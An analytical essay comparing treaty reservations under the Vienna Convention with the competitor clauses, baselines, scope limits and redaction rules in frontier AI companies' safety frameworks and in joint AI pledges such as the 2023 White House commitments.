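# Treaty reservations and the exceptions in voluntary AI safety commitments

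## What is a treaty reservation, and what resembles it in an AI commitment?

A treaty reservation is a statement a state makes when joining a treaty, declaring that some provisions will not bind it or will bind it only in a changed form. Since 2023, companies that build the most capable AI models have published promises to test their models for severe risks and to protect or hold back those that turn out to be dangerous. These promises contain exceptions. Lawyers and political scientists have studied how reservations affect treaties, but no published study appears to apply their findings to AI commitments. Doing so is therefore an inference, and its reliability depends on how closely an exception in an AI commitment resembles a reservation.

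The legal definition comes from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969. It has been in force since 27 January 1980, and the United Nations' status page, *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, lists 116 parties. Article 2(1)(d) defines a reservation as a unilateral statement that a state makes when signing, ratifying, accepting, approving or acceding to a treaty, and that "purports to exclude or to modify the legal effect of certain provisions" for that state (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, 1980). A state may call its statement a declaration or a clarification, but it is still a reservation if the state intends it to have that effect.

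Armenia has a reservation to the Vienna Convention itself. On 13 July 2006 it wrote that it "does not consider itself bound by the provisions of article 66", which covers settling certain disputes through courts, arbitration and conciliation. The United Nations treaty collection reproduces the reservation.

The Convention deals with reservations in only five articles, which leave gaps. The International Law Commission, the UN's body of jurists for codifying international law, worked for nearly eighteen years to fill them. Its special rapporteur, Alain Pellet, describes this work in *The ILC Guide to Practice on Reservations to Treaties*. The Commission produced guidance for states rather than a draft of a new convention. The guidelines are available in the Centre for International Law's *2011 Guide to Practice on Reservations to Treaties*.

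### The rules from filing to withdrawal

Under Article 19, a state may make a reservation unless the treaty prohibits it, the treaty allows only specified reservations that do not include it, or it is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Lawyers call the last condition the object and purpose test. Under the 2011 Guide, a reservation fails this test if it affects an essential element of the treaty in a way that impairs the treaty's reason for existing. States must also word a reservation clearly enough for others to understand its scope, because otherwise nobody can apply the test.

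A state must put its reservation in writing and send it to the other contracting states and to those entitled to join the treaty. If it makes the reservation when signing a treaty that still needs ratification, it must confirm the reservation when it ratifies. Each of the other states can object until twelve months after it is notified or until it joins the treaty itself, whichever is later. A state that does not object by then is treated as having accepted the reservation. Ordinarily, the reserving state's consent to the treaty takes effect once one other contracting state accepts the reservation.

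This rule does not apply in three situations. A reservation that the treaty expressly authorises needs no acceptance. If only a few states negotiated the treaty, and each joined on the condition that all would apply the whole treaty, every party must accept the reservation. If the treaty founds an international organisation, that organisation's competent organ decides whether to accept the reservation.

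When a state objects to another state's reservation, the treaty still enters into force between them unless the objecting state clearly declares that it does not want this. The only provisions that do not apply between them are those the reservation concerns, and only to the extent of the reservation.

The result is a separate relationship between each pair of states. Suppose Article 5 of a treaty requires every party to report dangerous accidents to the others within thirty days. State A joins with a valid reservation that excludes Article 5. State B accepts the reservation. State C objects but keeps treaty relations with A, and State D objects and refuses treaty relations with A.

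| Pair | Does the treaty apply between them? | Does Article 5 apply between them? |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Yes | No, in either direction |
| A and C | Yes | No, in either direction |
| A and D | No | No |
| B and C, B and D, C and D | Yes | Yes |

B, which accepted the reservation, and C, which objected to it, end up in the same legal position. C's objection only puts its disapproval on record. Their positions would differ only if the reservation changed a provision instead of excluding it. If A had reserved the right to report within ninety days, the ninety-day rule would apply between A and B. It would not apply between A and C, and neither would the original deadline, to the extent that A's reservation affects it.

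The table also assumes that Article 5 is a duty that states owe one another in exchange. Many treaty duties are not exchanged in this way, such as a state's promise to respect the rights of people on its own territory. Under the 2011 Guide, a reservation by A to such a duty exempts A but leaves every other party's duties unchanged.

Article 22 lets a state tighten its commitment by withdrawing a reservation at any time, without the consent of the states that accepted it. The withdrawal takes effect for each of those states when it receives notice. Under the Guide, a state that has already joined a treaty can validly loosen its commitment by adding a reservation or widening an old one only if the treaty allows it or no other party opposes it.

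### Where the object and purpose test comes from

Before 1951, the traditional view was that a reservation was valid only if every party to the treaty accepted it. The Council of the League of Nations adopted a report to that effect in 1927, and the UN Secretary-General followed the same rule in administering treaties. The rule became hard to apply to the Genocide Convention of 1948, because some states attached reservations and others objected. In November 1950 the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether a state could be a party to the Convention while keeping a reservation that some parties accepted and others did not.

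In *Reservations to the Convention on Genocide* (1951), the International Court of Justice concluded by seven votes to five that a state could be a party to the Convention even if another party objected to its reservation, provided that the reservation was compatible with the Convention's object and purpose. The majority reasoned that states outlawing genocide have no private interests to bargain over, so it made little sense to speak of a balance of advantages between them. The compatibility test was meant to respect two wishes of the drafters. They wanted as many members as possible, so they could hardly have meant a single objection to a minor reservation to shut a state out. They also could not have meant to give up the Convention's purpose for "a vain desire to secure as many participants as possible".

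Although the test now applies widely, the judges set it out in an advisory opinion, in the abstract, about one convention. They also left the parties to apply it, with each state appraising a reservation "individually and from its own standpoint". They conceded that this would produce conflicting verdicts and called the disadvantages real. To limit those disadvantages, they relied on the assumption that states would want to preserve at least what was essential to the Convention.

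Article 19 of the Vienna Convention later made the test a general rule, and the test continued to produce conflicting verdicts. Seven decades on, lawyers still disagree about reservations to the Genocide Convention. The University of Birmingham's *From Rwanda to Sudan* discusses the dispute over Article IX, which gives the Court jurisdiction, and whether the many reservations to it have made that jurisdiction optional. The consequence of failing the test has also changed. In 1951 the Court said that a state with an incompatible reservation could not be a party. Under the 2011 Guide, such a reservation is void, and the state remains a party without the benefit of it unless it intended otherwise. Lawyers call this result severance.

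### Other ways to limit an obligation

States have several devices that resemble reservations. The most similar in appearance is the interpretative declaration, in which a state specifies what it takes a provision to mean. It does not change the obligation, states may generally make one at any time, and silence from the other parties does not count as agreement. Whether a statement is a reservation or an interpretative declaration depends on the legal effect the state intends, and states have a motive to blur the distinction. According to a United Nations document, Sir Humphrey Waldock warned at the conference that drafted the Vienna Convention that states usually make interpretative declarations to avoid the law on reservations. The 2011 Guide partly addresses this by applying the rules on reservations when a state makes its consent to the treaty conditional on its own interpretation.

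A treaty itself can also contain exceptions. In a 2000 report to the Commission, Pellet distinguished restrictive clauses, which narrow an obligation permanently and for everyone, from escape clauses, which let a party suspend an obligation in specific cases and for a limited time.

Pellet's report describes two treaties that make similar exclusions in different ways. The European Convention for the Peaceful Settlement of Disputes has a restrictive clause, which excludes disputes about facts that predate the convention and matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction. The clause applies to all parties, whether they want it or not. The Revised General Act for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes permits nearly identical exclusions, but only for a state that claims them when it joins. These exclusions are reservations, and anyone can see which states made them.

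Derogation is the best-known use of an escape clause. Under Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a state may depart from some obligations in time of war or another emergency "threatening the life of the nation". It may do so only as far as the situation strictly requires, and it must keep the Secretary-General of the Council of Europe informed of its measures and its reasons. Other states stay bound in full while it does so. (Pellet himself files Article 15 under "savings clauses" and keeps the word derogation for releases that the other parties must authorise, but the article's own term is derogation.)

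Denunciation means leaving a treaty. Under the Vienna Convention, a state may leave on the terms the treaty sets or with the consent of all the parties. If the treaty has no terms on leaving, a state may leave only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to, and it must give at least twelve months' notice. It must normally leave the whole treaty rather than single articles, but some treaties let a party withdraw from a section years after joining. The International Law Commission (2000), in a draft commentary on its guidelines, classed these later exits as partial denunciations rather than reservations, because a reservation is a condition that a state sets when it joins.

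### Safety frameworks and joint pledges

A safety framework is a company's published policy for testing its most capable AI models for severe risks and responding to any it finds. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company policy appeared that September. By December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published a framework, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

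METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger protection. One threshold in the version of Anthropic's framework that METR reviewed is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company promises that when a model reaches a threshold, it will secure the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained model, against theft and take measures against misuse once the model is in service. Nine frameworks contain conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development.

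The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes this as a two-stage "if-then" structure. A company first checks whether the model has an ability that could enable extreme harm. If it does, the company judges whether the model is acceptable to deploy or train further once the safeguards are in place.

There is no agreed baseline for judging whether a risk is acceptable. Some thresholds use a fixed one. OpenAI, for example, measures a model's help to would-be weapon makers against the tools available in 2021. Others use marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what already exists, including rivals' models. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that a fixed baseline may put a careful developer at a disadvantage when others proceed with weaker safeguards, and that measuring marginal risk may let the accepted level of risk gradually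 rise.

A joint pledge is a commitment that several companies or states adopt together, usually without legal force. The main example for safety frameworks is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies adopted at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 and four more joined later. Among other things, the signatories agreed to publish frameworks of the kind just described.

### How far the comparison holds

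A treaty reservation and an exception in an AI commitment both let the author make a public promise while keeping some freedom, and both leave outsiders unsure how much of the promise remains. Some of the methods lawyers use to assess reservations also work for AI commitments. A reader can judge an exception by its effect rather than its label, so a "clarification" that lets a company release a model it would otherwise have held back counts as an exception. A reader can also apply the object and purpose test by asking whether the exception affects something essential to the commitment. Neither method requires treaty law to apply or companies to behave like states.

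The law on treaty reservations does not apply to AI commitments, because the Vienna Convention covers treaties between states and a company's policy is not an agreement with anyone. Domestic law may supply some of the missing rules. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large developers to write their own framework, publish it and comply with it.

The main difference between a treaty reservation and an exception in an AI commitment is who writes the text. A state makes a reservation to a text that many governments negotiated, so anyone can compare the two and see what the state has excluded. A company writes both the promise and its exceptions, and there is no fuller text to compare them with. The company can therefore get the effect of an exception by promising less in the first place. A count of exceptions would miss this, so a framework with no exceptions may be weaker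 than one with five.

A company's framework, with its exceptions, resembles a state's declaration accepting the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice more closely than it resembles a treaty reservation. A state may make such a declaration on its own, and states often attach conditions. The Court has held that these conditions define what the state accepted and do not reduce a wider acceptance, since the state never gave one. The International Law Commission concluded that they are not reservations in the treaty sense.

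No rival, government or customer has to accept a company's exception to its AI commitment, there is no twelve-month period for objecting, and an objection has no fixed legal effect. One company's framework also creates no duties between it and another company, so an exception cannot change those duties pair by pair, as a reservation can between states. When parties disagree about a treaty reservation, other states, courts and treaty bodies can each assess it within their powers. METR compared twelve company frameworks and found that all had some provision for accountability, but each company chose its own.

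Company promises are looser than even a heavily reserved treaty because companies can more easily add exceptions later. All twelve frameworks provide for their own revision, so a company can add an exception in a new version. A state that has already joined a treaty can do the same only if no other party opposes it or a treaty clause allows partial exit.

Joint pledges are closer to the treaty model because they have a common text. If one signatory attached a statement limiting what it accepted, that statement would work as a reservation, though it would not legally be one. An exception in the shared text is a restrictive clause or an escape clause, which every signatory can use.

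Many exceptions in company frameworks are also closer to escape clauses than to reservations. A reservation limits an obligation from the start, whereas an escape clause applies only if a specified event happens, such as a competitor releasing a dangerous model without the safeguards that the company wants to relax. Such a clause resembles Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, which lets parties suspend a treaty after another party's material breach, except that the competitor may have broken no promise. Findings about reservations apply to these clauses only if companies write them for the same reasons that states make reservations. They would not apply if companies write the clauses for unlikely emergencies while states make reservations to duties they already expect to breach.

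Escape clauses in treaties can come with conditions. Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights sets a high threshold for its use, limits how far a state may depart from its obligations, and requires the state to report what it has done. Other governments agreed to these conditions. A company can write the same conditions into its own escape clause, but it has no negotiating partner to insist on them.

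## What exceptions do AI companies' safety frameworks contain?

The exceptions in safety frameworks fall into six main types. A competitor clause lets a company weaken or delay safeguards because of what a rival does. A baseline can exclude a risk from consideration by comparing a model with what people could already get elsewhere. Some clauses limit a promise to certain models or uses, some exempt trusted users from safeguards, and some let the company redact what it publishes. A company can also describe a measure as a plan or recommendation, which leaves it free not to carry it out.

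Companies revise these documents often, so any description of them needs a date. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026, the fifth version that year. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version was under way, but OpenAI was still applying the framework on 1 September 2026, according to its *Path to Astra*. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon as of October 2025, and those companies may have changed them since. The review counted thirteen published frameworks, one more than METR did, and at least six of them referred, openly or by implication, to a model's risk relative to competitors' models.

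### Competitor clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first framework, published in 2023, had no competitor clause. The company added one in April 2025. It covers cases where another developer builds or releases a system that reaches either of OpenAI's two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical", without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. In biology, for example, a model reaches High if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats, and Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

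OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that the rival has done this. It may then lower the safeguards it requires in that capability area, on three conditions:

- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
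- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs. Top management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions. The clause does not require anyone outside the company to confirm what the rival did.

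These conditions resemble those that Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights sets for derogations, but Article 15 also requires a state to report when its emergency measures have ended. OpenAI's clause has no end date and no duty to restore the old safeguards. The duty to stay more protective than the rival would require OpenAI to raise its safeguards again only if the rival's safeguards reached the lowered level.

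OpenAI also takes rivals' behaviour into account, less conspicuously, whenever its Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. One of the things the group considers is "the baseline risk from other deployments", which covers other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds and any public evidence of how those companies protect them. On a natural reading, the group could find modest safeguards sufficient because rivals' models are poorly protected. The three conditions would not apply, because OpenAI would not have lowered the level it requires. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but it may redact or summarise it.

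In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It has no competitor clause, but it does not repeal the one in the April 2025 Preparedness Framework, because OpenAI (2026) announced the day it released the new document that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

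Google DeepMind's competitor clause was broader. In February 2025 the company wrote that its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols", but it cut that line in September 2025. According to Williams and colleagues, the September version still lets the company adjust its security levels if a model's capabilities are not "meaningfully different from other publicly available models that have weaker security". This exception covers only security against theft of the model, and it depends on comparing particular models. A thief gains little from stealing a model when an equivalent is easier to obtain. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to allow a similar comparison with open models for security risks, but Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether the code allows one for other safety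 risks.

### Anthropic's plans, recommendations and competitor scenarios

Anthropic widened its exceptions between 2023 and 2024. In 2023 the company allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with government authorities. In October 2024 it adopted a clause saying it might lower its own safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. It would then also press for regulation in the United States.

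Both clauses were exceptions to a firm promise. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the original promise as a commitment to pause development and deployment if adequate safeguards were not ready. Anthropic dropped the promise in version 3.0, in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

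Anthropic's current policy separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally". This matters more for some thresholds than for others. For models that can help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to keep or improve its existing protections. It also expects to meet its industry recommendation for these models, but does not guarantee this.

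The gap between what Anthropic recommends and what it plans to do itself is much wider for models that can automate AI research. It recommends that a developer make a strong argument that nobody, including a team backed by a leading state, will become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using the model or stealing it. It expects this to require roughly the fourth of the research organisation RAND's five security levels. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security research projects, keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development, assess its models' alignment systematically, improve its internal search for ways around its safeguards, and publish the results with outside review. It could still fall short of its recommendation even if it did all of this.

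Appendix A of the policy partly closes the gap by tying Anthropic's conduct to that of its competitors. Two of its three scenarios involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic considers that threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold also counts as met if the pace of AI progress doubles, or Anthropic expects it to, plausibly because of automation.

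The appendix's first scenario, "Anthropic in the lead", applies when Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed to get it. The duty lasts until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

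The scenario "Competitors have strong safety measures" applies when there is strong evidence that every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can make such an argument. In that case, Anthropic will match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, as far as it can tell, and will delay until it does.

The last scenario, "General upleveling", applies when strong evidence shows that a competitor has adopted a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but does not necessarily promise a delay.

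The scenarios do not commit Anthropic to delay if even one careless competitor has caught up. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals all have highly capable models, and only one of the rivals can show that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment to delay when Anthropic is in the lead does not apply, because it is not in the lead. The commitment based on strong safety measures does not apply either, because it requires those measures from every such competitor. Anthropic would still have to try to copy the careful rival's safeguards where they are better and affordable.

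OpenAI must confirm what a rival has done before it may lower its safeguards, so uncertainty about rivals keeps the safeguards in place. Anthropic's commitments to delay apply only when the evidence about competitors is clear or strong, so the same uncertainty leaves it free to proceed. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgment.

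Anthropic's policy puts a procedural check on arguments from marginal risk. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve the report and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that Anthropic set up to help oversee its public mission. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the report.

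A separate disclosure rule applies if Anthropic finds that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry and it relies even partly on marginal risk to justify continuing. It must then report how its capabilities and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its assessment, what benefits it sees in continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. This rule can therefore apply even when marginal risk plays too small a part in the argument to require the board's approval.

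Approval by the board and the Trust is the closest equivalent in Anthropic's policy to the acceptance that treaty law requires from other parties, but it comes from the company's own governing bodies.

### Baselines that define a risk away

A company that measures marginal risk has to choose a baseline. Suppose a novice has a 1% chance of making a certain weapon with the tools available in 2021, a 5% chance with a rival's current model and a 6% chance with the company's new model. The new model adds five percentage points if the baseline is 2021 but only one if the baseline is the rival's model, and the company might consider one point too little to require any safeguards.

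In its 2026 legal framework, OpenAI kept the tools of 2021 as its fixed baseline for biological and chemical threats. Anthropic uses the best AI models of 2023 as a reference point in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A fixed baseline excludes only what people could already do by its baseline date, so a rival cannot shift it by releasing a dangerous model.

Meta's baseline can move because its February 2025 framework set thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, meaning a particular way of causing catastrophic harm. A model reaches the "critical" threshold only if the scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Read literally, this test would let two companies with equally dangerous models each deny that its own was critical, because the other's model would enable the same scenario. Williams and colleagues found it unclear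 how Meta applies the test in practice, so the company's conduct may be better than this literal reading suggests.

Meta's test applies earlier than OpenAI's competitor clause. OpenAI has a required level of safeguards and must announce when it lowers that level because of a rival. If Meta concludes that a model is below the threshold because similar models exist, it has not lowered any required safeguards, so it has no change to announce or later reverse. An outsider would have to look for the exception in Meta's explanation of why the threshold did not apply.

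Microsoft and Amazon use looser wording, which could allow either a narrow comparison with other tools or a broad one. Microsoft considers the "marginal capability uplift" that a model provides over other available tools and information, including open-weights models, whose parameters anyone can download. Amazon asks whether a model gives material uplift "in excess of other publicly available research or existing tools", and those tools might include rivals' models.

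The table compares the main clauses that depend on other companies' models. "None reported" means Williams and colleagues describe no such rule in their review.

| Clause | Trigger | Who decides | Evidence needed | Disclosure | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: competitor clause | A rival builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Management, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | Rigorous confirmation, and a finding of no meaningful rise in overall risk | Public acknowledgement, and information showing stronger safeguards than the rival's | No end stated |
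| OpenAI: other deployments as baseline | Any judgment on whether safeguards suffice | Management, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | Review of rivals' models and public evidence of their safeguards | Reasoning for major deployments, possibly redacted | No end stated |
| Anthropic: duty to delay when in the lead | Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and no competitor will soon follow | Anthropic; the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy | Clear evidence about competitors | No separate rule; regular Risk Reports | When Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
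| Anthropic: duty to match careful competitors | All competitors with highly capable models can show that they contain the risk | Anthropic; the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy | Strong evidence about all of them | No separate rule; regular Risk Reports | The delay ends when Anthropic matches them |
| Anthropic: duty to copy better safeguards | A competitor has a significantly better safeguard at similar or lower cost | Anthropic; the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy | Strong evidence about the safeguard | No separate rule; regular Risk Reports | No end stated; no delay required |
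| Anthropic: approval of marginal-risk arguments | Marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Risk Report with internal feedback | Comparison with competitors and its role, if industry-wide risk is high | No end stated; new report every three to six months |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Public models have similar capabilities and weaker security | None reported | Comparison of capabilities and security | None reported | None reported |
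| Meta (February 2025) | The threat scenario could occur without this particular model | None reported | No clear method | None reported | None reported |
| Microsoft and Amazon (February 2025) | Other tools already give similar help | None reported | Comparison with available tools | None reported | None reported |

### Limits of scope, trusted users and redactions

Safety frameworks cover only certain models and risks. The most important limit concerns internal use, because a company can use a powerful model in its own research for months without releasing it. OpenAI applies its Preparedness Framework to every frontier model it plans to release. It also applies the framework to agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) that substantially advance what such systems can do, even if it uses them only internally. The required safeguards depend on the risk. If a model reaches the High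 level in biology, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse in place before external deployment. If a model reaches High in cybersecurity, OpenAI also requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour when it uses the model internally on a large scale. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear.

OpenAI's legal framework covers internal use only "in some cases", and only for the risk that a model gets around human oversight. In other respects it is broader than OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework. It includes harmful manipulation, whereas OpenAI removed persuasion from the voluntary framework in 2025. It also counts a risk as severe if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the voluntary framework sets the threshold at thousands of deaths.

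Anthropic's Risk Reports cover all its publicly deployed models. They cover an internal model only if the company determines that it could pose risks of sabotage or automated research significantly greater than those in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If such a model appears between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of making that determination. A slow determination therefore delays the disclosure without breaking the rule, even if the company is already using the model.

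Exemptions for trusted users serve people such as vaccine researchers, who may need answers that a company would refuse to give the public. Anthropic protects some models with classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests and answers for dangerous content, but it exempts certain trusted users from this screening. In an October 2024 plan that it called non-binding, Anthropic (2026) described vetting such users for their trustworthiness and the benefit of their work. That month's version of its policy required access controls and monitoring for trusted users, in place of the intensive adversarial testing required for general access.

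OpenAI treats trusted access as a safeguard. To show that a deployment is safe, the company may argue that the people with access will not use the model in ways that pose the risk in question. This argument depends on how well the company vets those people, and a narrow exemption can become broad if the company keeps adding to the trusted group.

Redactions can leave safeguards unchanged but still limit what outsiders can check. OpenAI may redact or summarise its published results "where necessary, such as to protect intellectual property or safety". Anthropic's reasons include legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and privacy, and its list is open-ended. Since July 2026 it has had to disclose each redaction in a Risk Report, and it aims to justify each one briefly. At least 200 employees receive the full text.

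Anthropic must also seek outside review if a report covers a highly capable model and is redacted so heavily that readers can't judge its conclusions. The reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust approves the choice. Reviewers see nearly everything and comment publicly on whether the redactions are reasonable. This limits the exception, although Anthropic's own leadership, board or Trust decides whether the redactions are heavy enough to require review.

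### Plans in place of commitments

Anthropic keeps many of its safety goals in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and describes them as public goals rather than "hard commitments". It may change them, but says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it cannot reach it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* includes a goal, set in February 2026, to build an internal method for finding ways around its chemical and biological safeguards by 1 January 2027. The method had to work at least as well as the combined efforts of everyone in the company's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for such discoveries. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed, and it completed the goal on 6 October 2026, which shows that a non-binding goal can still have real effects. If it had missed the date, it would have had to report the failure, but it would not have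 broken a promise.

Anthropic takes the same approach to the safeguards it describes in its Risk Reports. It will either keep its practices in line with the description or record and report the changes. It also says it should try hard to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk. A practice may therefore change, but outsiders can rely on learning about the change, usually in a later report.

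OpenAI has used similar language for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and offers initial guidelines while OpenAI works on a framework.

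Companies can also do more than their frameworks require. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified in its policy that it remains free to pause in situations Appendix A does not cover, and that it would strongly consider doing so. In November, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had delayed the first main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. It also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before using each frontier-advancing model for research on improving its successors.

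*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps "which we hope to formalize over time". The company also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026). Until Anthropic writes these voluntary measures into a commitment, it can stop them without needing an exception.

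### Two clauses under the object and purpose test

One can apply the object and purpose test to a company's framework by checking whether an exception impairs something essential to the promise. This use of the test is an inference from treaty law, and the result depends on how one states the framework's purpose.

OpenAI's competitor clause is narrow. The essential element of OpenAI's framework is the promise not to deploy very capable models until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. The clause loosens that promise in one capability area, after a confirmed event, and only if overall risk does not meaningfully rise. As written, it probably does not defeat the promise. Its weakest condition is that OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's, because almost any safeguard meets that condition if the rival has none. Much then depends on what counts as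 a "meaningful" rise in risk, which the clause does not define. If OpenAI treated a large increase as not meaningful, the clause would defeat the promise.

Google DeepMind's February 2025 exception was broad. It made the company's adoption of its safety protocols, the substance of the framework, depend on what others did. The line that Williams and colleagues quote sets no standard of evidence or minimum level of protection. If the framework's purpose was to make Google DeepMind's own models safe, the exception was incompatible with that purpose, because the company could have used it to set aside any of the protocols. The best defence is that the purpose was to reduce the total risk to society, which one company can do little about alone. That could justify an exception for safeguards that work only if every developer adopts them, but this exception was not limited to those.

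The test does not apply to Anthropic's recommendations for the industry, because an exception can defeat only a promise, and Anthropic has not promised to follow the recommendations unconditionally. The recommendations resemble the limits in a state's declaration accepting the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction, which define what the state accepted in the first place. Only a comparison of version 3.4 with version 2.2 shows what Anthropic gave up. In version 2.2, the company still promised not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

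## What exceptions do joint AI pledges contain?

The exceptions in joint AI pledges usually limit which models are covered, let each signatory set its own standard, or leave important terms undefined. A signatory only occasionally accepts part of a text and excludes the rest, as a state does with a treaty reservation. The pledges' legal force ranges from none, for AI summit declarations, to that of a treaty.

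### The Paris and New Delhi declarations

About sixty countries endorsed the statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI at the Paris summit in February 2025, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. The British government said the statement gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

More than eighty countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the declaration of the February 2026 New Delhi summit. The declaration relied on voluntary, non-binding initiatives. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said at the summit that his government rejected global governance of AI. His remark excluded no provision of the declaration, so in treaty terms it was at most close to an interpretative declaration.

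Declarations of this kind need few exceptions because they require few specific actions. A government that dislikes one passage can sign and state its objection, or decline to sign without losing any legal rights.

### The 2023 White House commitments

Seven companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* noted that the pledges were non-binding and covered only future models better than those then available. Eight more companies joined in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability.

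In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), which the September companies signed, commitments that mention particular models apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current most advanced model produced by the company". The July companies' threshold was the best model in the whole industry.

Suppose models could be scored on overall power, and the industry's best model scores 90 while one company's best scores 60. If that company releases a model that scores 70, the September text covers it but the July text does not. Now suppose the company with the 90-point model releases a cheaper one that scores 85 but is much better at biology. Both texts use overall power as the test, so neither covers this model, although it may be the more dangerous of the two models.

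The word "current" in the September text is also ambiguous. If it refers to the day a company signed, the exception covers fewer new models every year, since nearly all of them surpass the company's best model of 2023. If it refers to the day of each release, the exception is permanent and excludes every model weaker than the company's flagship from the pledge.

Several of the individual commitments in the September text have limits of their own:

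- Companies promised a detailed programme of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, for "all major public releases of new models within scope". A company can therefore use a model internally without testing it in this way.
- They promised to publish safety evaluations, but results on dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose".
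- They promised watermarks or records of origin for AI-generated audio and images, but not for text. This covers only systems that a company introduces after it has developed the watermarking method, and there is no deadline for developing one. Content that people can easily recognise as artificial, such as an assistant's default voice, is exempt.
- They promised to join a forum that can help share information on risks, in a manner consistent with "privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations". A company chooses its own contracts, so it could create a limit on sharing by signing a confidentiality agreement.

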